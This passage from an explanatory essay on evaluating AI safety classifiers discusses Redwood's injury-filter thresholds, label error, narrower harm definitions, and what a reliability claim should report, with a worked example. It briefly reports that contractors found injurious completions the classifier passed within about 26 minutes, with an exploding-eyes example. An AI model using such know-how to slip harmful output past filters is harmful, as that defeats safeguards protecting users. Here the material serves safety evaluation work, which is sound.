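Cleaning has limits too. The researchers rechecked only questions that some model had failed, so a wrong answer stayed in the key if every model agreed with it. The cleaned tests are also small, so a model with a perfect score on the 274 questions in the cleaned GSM8K could still fail on 1.1% of similar ones. A harm test without ambiguous items would provide no evidence about borderline cases.

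### Conservative thresholds and narrower definitions

A developer might try to avoid the error floor by blocking anything remotely suspicious. Redwood did this by setting very low thresholds. Raters compared the quality of filtered and unfiltered completions, where a score of 50% meant the two were equal. The team chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident of a score above 48%.

In a final check on 5,000 prompts, the four classifiers scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, although they rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. These rejections did little harm because a story can continue in many ways. A chatbot that blocked a quarter of its acceptable answers might have no good alternative, especially when answering a factual question.

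Strict thresholds make real failures rarer without making labels more accurate. In the example of a million outputs, if a stricter threshold cut real failures from ten to one, labelers would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. The developer would also need ten times as many outputs to verify the lower rate.

Redwood's thresholds let some blatant failures through. The final classifier gave a completion in which a man's eyes explode a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the 0.18% threshold for blocking it. A lower threshold would have blocked it, but the team had already chosen the lowest one that met their quality standard.

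Narrowing the definition of catastrophe is a better way to deal with label error. If only vivid descriptions of injury count as failures, labelers might miss only 1% of failures and wrongly flag only one acceptable output in 100,000. In a million outputs with ten real failures, they would then flag about 20, half of them correctly, and reviewers could check all 20 in an afternoon.

The resulting claim would cover fewer injuries. None of Redwood's four misses describes an injury vividly, so under this definition every classifier would have had a perfect score. But the test set would have contained fewer injuries. If 1,000 of the 2,447 were vivid, a perfect score would still have been consistent with a true miss rate of up to 0.3%. And the exploding eyes would count as a failure under any definition, so the classifiers would still have failed under attack.

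### What a reliability claim should report

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark score from reliability, the probability that a system will work without failure in future use under stated conditions. Redwood's final classifier shows why the conditions matter. It missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in random text, but contractors needed only 26 minutes on average to find a new injury that it would pass.

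Drawing on traditional software engineering, Zhao lists what a reliability test should specify, including the conditions of use, who or what decides whether a failure occurred, whether failures depend on one another, and how long the result remains valid. For a claim based on harm labels, a developer should report at least:

- the written definition of harm, and how labelers handled borderline cases
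- where the outputs came from, and whether anyone was trying to cause failures
- how many outputs people judged, flagged and confirmed as harmful
- how many hidden failures of each kind the labelers and reviewers caught
- the upper bound on the failure rate, and the assumptions behind it
- the version of the system and the dates of the test

A claim that met these requirements might read:

> Using version 3 of our definition, labelers judged 400,000 replies, each from a different conversation chosen at random from June's traffic. They flagged 430, and reviewers confirmed none as harmful. The same people caught 188 of 200 harmful replies that we had hidden in the sample, covering eight kinds of harm. If they catch real failures of these kinds equally often, the system produces fewer than one such failure per 120,000 replies, with at least 92% confidence. This result does not cover other kinds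 of harm, deliberate attacks or later versions of the system.

The calculation uses a catch rate of 90%, the low end of the range consistent with 188 catches out of 200. The confidence is below 95% because either the catch rate or the failure count could be misleading by chance.

Even with this claim, readers could miss a weakness if the developer reported only the total of 188. Suppose there were 25 hidden replies of each kind, and 10 of the 12 that people missed were coded threats. People would then have caught only 15 of the 25 coded threats, and the upper bound for that kind of harm would be at least one in 80,000.
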